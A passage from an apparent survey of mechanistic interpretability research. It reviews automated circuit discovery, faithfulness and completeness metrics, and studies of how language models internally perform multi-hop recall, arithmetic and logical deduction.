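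4. Ablate the edge temporarily by giving the receiving node the sender's value from the corrupted prompt. Edges that the algorithm has already removed stay ablated in the same way.
5. Run the original prompts and compare the predictions with those of the full model. If the match gets worse by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. After the last node, return the surviving edges as the circuit.

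The comparison in step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The rule for removing an edge is

*D*(*G* ‖ *H* without the edge) − *D*(*G* ‖ *H*) < τ

Each decision takes its own run of the model, so ACDC becomes slow on large graphs.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already explained by hand. One was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the manual circuit, and found all five of that circuit's component types. On the indirect-object task with τ = 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

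The result depends heavily on the threshold. At τ = 0.0575 the circuit left out the negative name movers, which work against the right answer. At τ = 0.00398 ACDC found them, but it also kept 443 edges and included heads that the manual study had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues replaced the divergence with the logit difference, ACDC missed the negative heads at every threshold, because its rule treats removing a head that lowers the logit difference as an improvement.

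A greedy search also handles redundancy poorly. If two parallel routes each suffice for the answer, ACDC discards the one it visits first and keeps the other, and its output doesn't show that the discarded route would also have worked. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order of visiting edges affected the result.

### Edge pruning: learning which edges to keep

ACDC decides on each edge once, in a fixed order. Edge pruning decides on all of them together by optimisation. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). Every edge gets a mask value *z* between 0 and 1, and the receiving component takes in a mixture:

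value on the edge = *z* × (value on the original prompt) + (1 − *z*) × (value on the corrupted prompt)

The edge works normally when *z* = 1 and is fully ablated when *z* = 0. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to ablate as many edges as possible and keep the predictions close to those of the full model. Conmy and colleagues had earlier adapted Subnetwork Probing similarly, but with one mask per component.

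A hard choice between keeping and removing an edge has no useful gradient, so these methods need an approximation during training. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe the one used by DiscoGP, a related method. Each edge has a learnable number that sets how likely it is to stay open. In the forward pass, the method adds random noise to this number and rounds the result to open or closed. In the backward pass, it uses the gradient of the unrounded value. The quantity to minimise is, in simplified form,

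loss = mismatch on the task + λ × (average probability that an edge is open)

where λ sets the price of keeping edges. A higher λ gives a smaller circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which required 32 H100 GPUs. They point out that even a very sparse circuit in a model this size can have hundreds of edges, and that explaining what each one does remains hard. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the full model computes them.

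### Faithfulness and completeness

Any of these procedures returns a subgraph, so a researcher needs a way to tell whether it explains the behaviour. The usual scores correspond to sufficiency and necessity. Let *m* be a measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference, averaged over prompts. Write *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit, *C̄* for everything outside it and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated. Then *m*(*C*) is the score when only the circuit works normally and the rest is ablated. Arora and colleagues, who ablate a unit by setting it to its average over a dataset, define

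faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

completeness = (*m*(*C̄*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low score means that the circuit is complete. A score of 0 means that none of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated.

In an example with invented numbers, *m* is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Springfield" on the Dallas prompt. Its value is 6 in the full model, 1 with every unit ablated, 5 with only the circuit intact, and 3 with only the circuit ablated.

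faithfulness = (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8

completeness = (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.4

The circuit reproduces 80% of the behaviour, but the model still produces 40% of it without the circuit. Other parts of the model must be able to produce some of the same behaviour, which the faithfulness score alone would not have shown.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A search that maximises the logit difference can drop components that suppress the right answer, so the circuit scores higher than the model it is meant to explain. Conmy and colleagues found indirect-object circuits with a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. This is one reason they prefer the divergence, which penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as for being wrong.

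Wang and colleagues had used a stricter version of completeness. They required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the removal of any set *K* of the circuit's heads:

incompleteness for *K* = |*m*(*C* without *K*) − *m*(*M* without *K*)|

Choosing the whole circuit as *K* gives the numerator of the completeness score above, apart from its sign. Other choices of *K* can reveal redundancy that this one misses, but there are too many to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built by a greedy search to maximise the score.

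Their 26-head circuit retained 87% of the model's logit difference. It passed the completeness tests with random sets of heads and with whole groups, but the greedy search found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But it failed the completeness tests more easily, so measuring faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete circuit.

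### Scores depend on the ablation

Both scores require the researcher to ablate part of the model, and no ablation method is neutral. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) surveyed the methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that small, seemingly unimportant changes to the ablation can greatly change faithfulness scores. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

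The choice of replacement activations also affects the search. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with activations from corrupted prompts and again with zeros, and scored how well it recovered a reference circuit. The score is the area under a curve that plots edges correctly found against edges wrongly included as the threshold varies. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Zeros |
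|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Proportion of x's in a list (compiled model) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled model) | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The compiled models are tiny transformers whose weights researchers generated from a known program, so their true circuits are known. Zero ablation recovered both circuits exactly. For the other tasks, the reference is a circuit that people worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues caution that such circuits probably contain extra edges and miss important ones, so a low score on these tasks may partly reflect errors in the reference. Still, zero ablation did better on the compiled models and worse on all the other tasks, so neither ablation is a safe default for every task.

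Part of this dependence is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims, as in the Dallas and Chicago example. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each ablated head with its average over sentences with three different names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, so the circuit could have passed the test without detecting the repetition. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to be precise about what a circuit is meant to explain.

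Results are still hard to compare between papers because each research codebase tends to fix its own choice of ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues' finding that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The software library from Seth, Gosalia and colleagues reports six checks on a circuit instead of a single faithfulness score.

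### Token positions

Wang and colleagues specified the token position at which each head acts. Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and position. Automated methods usually treat an edge as equally relevant at every position in the prompt.

Conmy and colleagues tested the ACDC algorithm on the documentation task, where a small model has to predict which variable name comes next. An earlier manual study had found that one head in layer 1 does two different jobs at two different positions. ACDC recovered the head but could not separate the jobs, because its graph used a single node for that head across all positions. Conmy and colleagues left positions out of the graph to save time on long prompts, and they note that the algorithm does not require this.

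Averaging over many prompts also requires each token position to play the same role in every prompt, but ordinary prompts differ in length. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, address this with a dataset schema, which labels spans of tokens that have a similar meaning across examples. In the indirect-object task, the labels could be "first mention of the subject" and "second mention of the subject", wherever those words fall. They also extended edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of edges, to score each edge separately at different positions. They report a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than earlier work, so position-blind circuits may be larger partly because they include edges at tokens where those edges do nothing.

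### Several mechanisms behind one task

The methods described so far average their measurements over a set of prompts and return one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false.

They first deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks: addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. Neither task's circuit explained the other task. The addition circuit scored a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on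 addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

The mixed circuit mostly combined the other two. Of its edges, 28% occurred in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Its high faithfulness therefore did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms. It may have been able to include both because it was large. Llama's graph has on the order of a million edges, so a 5% circuit can contain about 50,000.

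Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule that determined the right answer. For each pair of related variants, they found a circuit on one and tested it on the other. They counted the circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the second variant than a circuit found on that variant, by more than sampling noise could explain. They made 136 comparisons across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

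| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other. Some failures were large, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who tested only questions about the first object would have overestimated how general the circuit was.

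Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before searching for circuits. They estimated how much each edge contributes on each prompt, clustered prompts with similar patterns without using task labels, and found one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task.

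The clusters were less informative within a task. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the clusters separated the two variants, but only four of the resulting sets of circuits divided the prompts clearly, and a fifth did so weakly. Random splits produced such a division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues therefore treat a cluster as a hypothesis about a mechanism that still needs testing.

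### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Grouping the prompts would not help if several circuits could explain the same prompts. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for such alternatives, mostly sheaves, which they define as subgraphs that still perform the task when every edge outside them is set to zero. They found one sheaf with DiscoGP, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

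For the indirect-object task, this gave two sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they had only 96 edges in common, 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. On the other tasks Chen and colleagues tried, the overlap between two successful sheaves was between 5.1% and 11.0%. When they ran 20 searches on the indirect-object task, only 11 edges appeared in every result, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, and with only the random starting point changed, 20 edges appeared in every result and 6,560 in at least one, so the penalty was not the main reason the results varied.

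Chen and colleagues also found that ACDC produced different circuits on the indirect-object task when they changed the order in which it visited the heads in each layer. When ablated edges took values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. When ablated edges were set to zero, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 appeared in all of them.

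Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that many small contributions add up to the answer. If the model outputs the right name whenever their total passes some threshold, many different subsets of the contributions can pass it, and the number of possible subsets grows rapidly with model size. They prove that several faithful circuits with little overlap must then exist, under some assumptions about how nearly linear the model is. They argue that the alternative sheaves, unlike backup heads, are already active in a normal run.

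The experiments are better evidence that the sheaves are not unique than that they work independently. Ablating either of the two sheaves lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%, although more than 90% of the other sheaf's edges remained. If each sheaf could work on its own, the remaining one should have continued to work. Either the few shared edges matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes when one sheaf is missing.

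There is some evidence that the shared edges matter. Twenty random selections of this size would almost never have even one edge in common, so 11 is a small number but far above chance. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then reduced them to three, which lead from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, and on to the output. These three alone reached 86.7%.

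They then tested whether the three edges are indispensable. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they barred a new search from using all three, it found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy for the whole task. It found successful ones after they split the prompts by the order of the names. Their conclusion that no single edge is essential is sound, but the three together matter a great deal for the task as a whole.

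The three-edge path also shows how much an ablation can affect the answer. Head 7 in layer 10 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logit of a name they attend to. In the three-edge sheaf, the ablation sets the inputs that normally direct this head's attention to zero, so the head would attend about equally to every earlier token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, the sheaf solves the task by a shortcut that the full model may not use.

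How much runs agree also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues used edge pruning to match the model's whole distribution over next tokens, even the two least similar indirect-object circuits shared 34% of their combined edges. When they trained the masks only to get the right answer, the figure fell to 6.4%, because many subgraphs can choose correctly between two names. Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits they found causally relevant, but regard each as one of several valid explanations. On this evidence, a claim that a particular edge belongs to the mechanism should hold across several runs in which the starting point, the order of the search and the ablation change.

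## What tracing and circuits have shown about multi-step reasoning

A two-hop query requires the model to recall facts that the prompt doesn't state, whereas in the indirect-object task the circuit only has to select an answer that is already in the prompt. Researchers look for the bridge entity in the hidden states and ask whether the answer depends on it, but much of their evidence comes from decoding alone.

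### Reading a hidden state with Patchscopes

The logit lens often fails in early layers. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the model itself to translate its hidden states. The method copies a hidden state from one prompt into a run on another prompt, which is written to make the model describe what that state represents.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied this to queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The procedure has three steps:

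1. Run the query and save the residual stream at one position and layer.
2. Start a run on a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. At some layer of this run, overwrite the vector at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue writing.

If the model then describes John Lennon, the saved vector must have contained enough information to lead the model to him, because nothing else in the second run mentions the song. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the same kind of prompt to follow the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

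This doesn't prove that the vector already represented the name, because the layers that run after the insertion can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. A vector that represents only the song might still produce "John Lennon" if those layers look up its performer. Patchscopes may therefore be able to read an entity at an earlier layer than the one where the model resolves it in a normal run.

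Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used the technique to correct reasoning errors. On a task with two factual steps, patching hidden states raised accuracy from 19.57% to 50%, compared with 35.71% for chain-of-thought prompting. So the models often had the necessary facts but failed to combine them.

### The bridge entity and back-patching

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models. For each model, they collected some queries it answered correctly and some it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. They read hidden states at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and at the last token of the prompt ("is").

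The first two columns of results below cover correctly answered queries and show the average layer at which the entity first became readable, with the share of queries in which it ever did in brackets. The last column shows how often a repair called back-patching fixed the failed queries at each of the two positions.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, end of first hop | Answer, last token | Failures repaired, first hop / last token |
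|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 16.2 (73%) | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 16.9 (71%) | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 30.7 (86%) | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 13.5 (77%) | 63% / 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the first hop before the answer became readable at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the first hop, middle layers carry the result to the last token, and later layers resolve the second hop.

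The order of the two hops in this account comes from decoding. Biran and colleagues also tested the transfer between them by intervening with attention knockout. They blocked the last token from attending to the end of the first hop in seven neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model lost the right answer. They counted a transfer if this test or either of two decoding tests detected one, which happened in 78% to 97% of the correct cases, depending on the model. Because this figure combines the three tests, it doesn't show how often the answer depended on the transfer.

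Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test why the model fails when it has both facts. They suspected that the model sometimes resolves the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the model process the state through layers it had already passed. For 32% to 66% of the failed queries, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

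Back-patching is an intervention, and it shows that many failures can be corrected without new knowledge or training. The success rate is generous, however, because a question counted as corrected if any one pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. Crediting the extra layers for the whole improvement would also require knowing how often the same number of arbitrary patches produces the right answer by chance.

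The decoded layers are mixed evidence that late resolution causes the failures. In four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable later on failed queries than on correct ones, by at most three layers (in Llama 3 8B). In the other two, it became readable earlier. Back-patching also worked slightly better at the last token than at the end of the first hop in the four Llama models. Biran and colleagues take this as a sign that failures may be more common in the later stages.

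### Do the hops follow the order of the layers?

If a model solves a query one hop at a time, each intermediate entity should appear before the next. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on longer chains in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Their questions came from MQuAKE, a benchmark that labels every intermediate fact in questions of two to four hops. They analysed only the questions for which a model answered both the whole question and every separate hop correctly, which left 408 for GPT-J, only 42 of them with four hops, and 1,214 for Llama 3.

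They used the same Patchscopes prompt to record the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. The table gives the averages, computed without filtering the generated text.

| Model and hops | Position | First bridge | Second bridge | Third bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2 | End of subject | 4.35 | | | 3.81 |
| | Last token | 7.81 | | | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, 3 | End of subject | 3.60 | 5.24 | | 2.55 |
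| | Last token | 9.91 | 10.76 | | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, 4 | End of subject | 5.37 | 3.59 | 8.18 | 9.89 |
| | Last token | 13.00 | 11.68 | 10.27 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3, 2 | End of subject | 4.61 | | | 5.20 |
| | Last token | 11.81 | | | 10.11 |
| Llama 3, 3 | End of subject | 4.08 | 7.41 | | 2.63 |
| | Last token | 17.75 | 15.34 | | 4.64 |
| Llama 3, 4 | End of subject | 5.61 | 5.59 | 4.06 | 4.64 |
| | Last token | 19.43 | 13.18 | 6.08 | 4.24 |

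On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at the last token in layer 4.24 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the end of the subject only in layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. Comparing these two positions, the averages are inverted in only this one of the six combinations of model and chain length. At the last token alone, the answer became readable before every bridge entity in all the combinations except two-hop questions in GPT-J.

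Averages can hide what happens in individual questions, so Liu and colleagues also counted inversions in Llama 3. Among questions where both the first bridge entity and the answer were readable, the answer became readable strictly first in 37.2% of two-hop, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop questions. They write that they observed no inversion in two-hop queries, but that is true only of the averages.

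Some of the early readings may be accidents, because Patchscopes can generate nearly random text when it reads a shallow layer, and common names such as countries appear in that text by chance. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of generations least similar to the question, either across the whole dataset or within each question. The inversion on four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained under both filters, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 and 0.78. Patchscopes can also miss an entity that is present, so the bridge entity may have been available before the method could read it.

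To find out whether the early readings matter for the answer, Liu and colleagues reversed the usual direction of causal tracing. They ran the original question and replaced one activation with its value from a run in which they had added noise to the subject:

effect = P(answer in the clean run) − P(answer in the clean run with one corrupted activation)

Unlike causal tracing, this version tests whether the activation is necessary. In GPT-J, corrupting shallow activations at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting them at the subject, and the damage increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3, corrupting the last few tokens did much less damage than corrupting the subject. The early answer signal at the last token thus had a weaker causal effect in Llama 3, the model whose averages showed inversion, so the inversion is poor evidence that Llama 3 relies on that signal. The GPT-J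 result does suggest that some models use a route to the answer that doesn't require completing each hop first.

Liu and colleagues describe the answer as the product of several routes:

P(answer) = Σ over routes of P(route) × P(answer given that route)

One route reasons hop by hop, and another recalls the answer directly from the context. In this account, shallow layers recall many related facts at once, and attention in deeper layers extracts the relevant one. The formula expresses the hypothesis clearly, but the experiments don't estimate the weight of each route.

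The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that the bridge entity of a two-hop query is readable in early layers at the end of the subject, and that the answer usually becomes readable later at the last token. For Llama 3 8B, the average layers for the bridge entity and the answer were 8.9 and 13.5 in the 2024 study, and 4.6 and 10.1 in the 2026 one. Biran and colleagues expected other routes to exist, and their results include a similar reversal. At the last token, the answer became readable before the bridge entity did in three of their six models. A strict sequence of hops therefore describes many two-hop queries reasonably well, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule for longer chains.

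### Answers that skip the intermediate step

As with Dallas and Austin, a model may have learned to associate the subject directly with the answer. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this a factual shortcut in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*. Their example is the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games. A model could find the host country and then its continent, or it could have learned to associate the Games with Asia. Both routes give "Asia" until someone edits the model to say that the host is France. If the model still answers "Asia" after that, the edit changed a step that the shortcut doesn't use.

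Ju and colleagues looked for the source of such associations in Wikipedia, the kind of text that models train on. For more than two-thirds of 3,000 MQuAKE questions, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one paragraph. "Twitter" and "United States of America", the subject and answer of a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, appeared together 35,435 times. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump", from a question about Rivers's head of state, never did. Co-occurrence shows only that a model had an opportunity to learn a shortcut. The editing results are closer to a causal test, and Ju and colleagues use them to attribute about 20% of failed multi-hop edits to shortcuts.

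Biran and colleagues tried to filter out queries that a model could answer through a shortcut. They gave the model two incomplete versions of each query and dropped the query if either version produced the right answer. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", one version was "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out the song. A correct answer to it suggests that the model is guessing a popular person. The other version, "The spouse of Imagine is", leaves out the first relation, so a correct answer suggests a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono. The filter removed between 10% and 14% of the dataset, depending on the model.

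The filter can't catch every shortcut. A model might have learned "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" as a single composite relation, in which case it would fail on both incomplete prompts. A direct association might also make the right answer more likely without making it the model's top prediction.

Liu and colleagues instead required the model to answer every separate hop correctly. This excluded questions for which the model lacked one of the facts, but kept questions that it could also answer from the subject alone. Their questions come from the benchmark in which Ju and colleagues found so much co-occurrence, so shortcuts may account for part of the inversion. Liu and colleagues would not regard this as an objection, because they explain shortcuts as cases in which direct recall determines the answer. But the two studies selected different mixtures of reasoning and recall, which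 may explain some of their disagreement. Interventions on the intermediate step itself, like those of Arora and colleagues, are a more direct test.

### Arithmetic: separating the operands from the result

Arithmetic avoids some of these problems because an experimenter can choose the numbers freely. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) describe *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* as the first attempt to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning in these models. They considered it impractical to test every neuron in models with billions of parameters, so they tested the outputs of whole MLPs and attention layers at each token.

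The researchers used counterfactual inputs instead of adding noise. They paired two questions that had the same operator but different numbers, with result *r* for the first and *r*′ for the second. They then patched outputs from the run on the first question into the run on the second and measured how far the probabilities moved from *r*′ towards *r*.

With P for the probabilities in the unchanged run of the second question and P\* for those after the replacement, the indirect effect is

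½ × [ (P\*(*r*) − P(*r*)) / P(*r*) + (P(*r*′) − P\*(*r*′)) / P\*(*r*′) ]

Suppose that the replacement raises the probability of *r* from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers that of *r*′ from 0.40 to 0.20. The first term is 0.08 / 0.02 = 4 and the second is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, so the effect is their average, 2.5. Because the effect measures relative changes, it can be far above 1 and isn't comparable with the effects that Meng and colleagues reported in percentage points.

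In GPT-J, the effect was high in the first MLP at the operands, where the two questions differ. It was also high at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and in MLPs around layer 20. This pattern fits attention bringing the operands to the last token and MLPs then computing the result. But a component at the last token could also have a high effect just by passing on the operands.

Stolfo and colleagues separated these explanations with a control that used pairs of questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component's output between the two questions should still have an effect if the component carries the operands, but little effect if it carries only the result. The effect of the late MLPs fell sharply, while attention showed much the same pattern as before, with its peak still at layer 13. They conclude that MLPs 19 and 20 carry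 information about the result and that attention carries information about the operands. Both parts of this conclusion rest on interventions, so it is stronger than one based on the layer at which a number becomes readable.

These questions need only one operation. On questions with three operands, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others, GPT-J answered less than 10% correctly. Stolfo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on such questions, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. After fine-tuning, the middle-to-late MLPs at the last token had a strong effect that they had lacked before. This links the same part of the network to success at a two-operation task, but it doesn't show that the model computes the ratio before the difference.

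### Propositional logic in one pass

Logic problems can require an intermediate conclusion and give all the facts in the prompt, so that the model can't answer from recalled associations. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", which the model should complete with "True". Changing B to True makes C False. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on problems covering 11 logical rules, with one or two hops. The models had to answer without writing any steps.

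They divided each prompt into its facts, its logical expression and its query, and ablated each part at every layer by replacing its activations with their average over the prompt's tokens. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late ones. A model that processed the parts in the order they appear might show the same pattern, so they repeated the test with the expression before the facts. The stages stayed in the same order in all four models. However, the query's late effect is expected, since the model predicts its answer from the last token, as in the late site of Meng and colleagues' map.

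In activation patching experiments, Chen, Yan and colleagues changed one fact in the prompt and then restored the residual stream at one token at a time. The effect was concentrated at the fact's truth value in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the query in late layers. Information seems to collect at the tokens that end each part of the prompt.

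The truth values of the facts still had some effect in late layers, and the effect was larger for two-hop problems than for one-hop ones. Among rules with the same number of hops, those that were harder for a model had a larger late effect, with an average correlation of 0.449 across models and prompt orders. The researchers suggest that the model uses the original facts again when the representation it has passed forward can't hold everything. The patching shows that the fact tokens affect the answer in late layers, but this explanation of the correlation is still an interpretation.

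Next they identified three types of attention head by inspecting attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to commas in early layers, transmission heads gather information within a part of the prompt, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to truth values from middle layers onward. They then ablated heads to test whether these types matter. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, ablating 64 transmission heads lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 57.4%, close to chance for a true-or-false answer. Ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the probability gap between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating 64 random heads outside the three types raised it by 0.04.

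The results were less clear in the other model families. In Llama, ablating eight heads of any type did about as much damage as ablating more, so the ablations didn't distinguish the heads' roles. Mistral's accuracy also fell sharply after random ablations. The interventions therefore support the sequence of stages in all four models, but they support distinct roles for the heads mainly in Qwen3.

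These findings describe only successful reasoning, since Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts for which a model answered both the original and the changed version correctly. When the facts came first, about 75% of pairs met this condition for the Qwen3 models, but only 35% to 38% did for Llama and Mistral. The smaller sets may also contain more lucky guesses, because a model guessing between two answers would get both versions right fairly often.

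### Deduction written out step by step

The final answer token in a written deduction reveals little about how the model chose its reasoning steps. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the tokens at which the model chooses them. Their prompts give a set of facts and rules, labelled with letters, and worked examples in a compact symbolic notation. At each step the model must choose one or two premises it has already proved, apply a rule to them, and add the conclusion to its list.

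Nguyen and colleagues first ran correct reasoning traces through four models and recorded the probability of each token. Most tokens with a probability below 0.8 fell at one of three decisions: which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. They then made pairs of prompts that lead to different choices at one of these points, restored the output of one attention head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the original choice recovered.

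The researchers classified a head as reading information if restoring its output at the altered text had an effect, and as helping to make the choice if restoring it just before the choice had an effect.

| What the researchers altered | Role of heads at the altered text | Role of heads just before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Read the fact | Select a premise |
| The conditions of two rules | Read the conditions | Match the conditions to proved premises |
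| A rule that the trace uses | Read the rule | Select a rule |
| The search order in the worked examples | Read the search order | Follow the search order |

Reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the heads that make the choices. Among the choice heads, those that match rule conditions came first, then those that follow the search order, those that select premises and rules, and finally those that determine when to stop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single head restored more than 30 percentage points of probability when the choice was between rules. Many heads had several roles, and the combinations differed between models.

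Nguyen and colleagues next used path patching to measure connections between pairs of heads. In Llama, for example, heads in layers 11 and 12 passed information about a rule's conditions to a head in layer 19. Wang and colleagues had held the other heads fixed, but the formula in the 2026 study doesn't include that restriction, so a measured connection may pass through other heads.

To test whether the heads are necessary, the researchers set the most important ones for all three decisions, about 3% of all heads, to zero throughout the prompt and the generated text. On the synthetic problems, the share of correct inference steps fell almost to zero in every model, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and about 50% in Llama. Removing an equal number of random heads did far less damage.

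The heads also mattered on two established benchmarks of deductive reasoning, which suggests that they are not specific to the synthetic problems. After the ablation, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, where answers are true or false, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which adds "uncertain" as a third option. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining correct answers mainly to guessing after an incorrect chain of reasoning. The models still wrote out steps in the same format but could no longer choose the right steps.

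The evidence that these heads are specific to deduction was weaker. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, removing the heads for one decision at a time did about as much harm as removing random heads, but removing the heads for all three decisions did substantially more. Nguyen and colleagues call the loss on general knowledge slight in their introduction but substantial, relative to random ablation, in their results. The second description fits their interpretation that broad knowledge tasks also use these heads. The heads are therefore necessary for deduction in this format but not used only for it. The study covered only attention, so it does not show what the MLPs contribute to each step.

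### Training a model to write its steps

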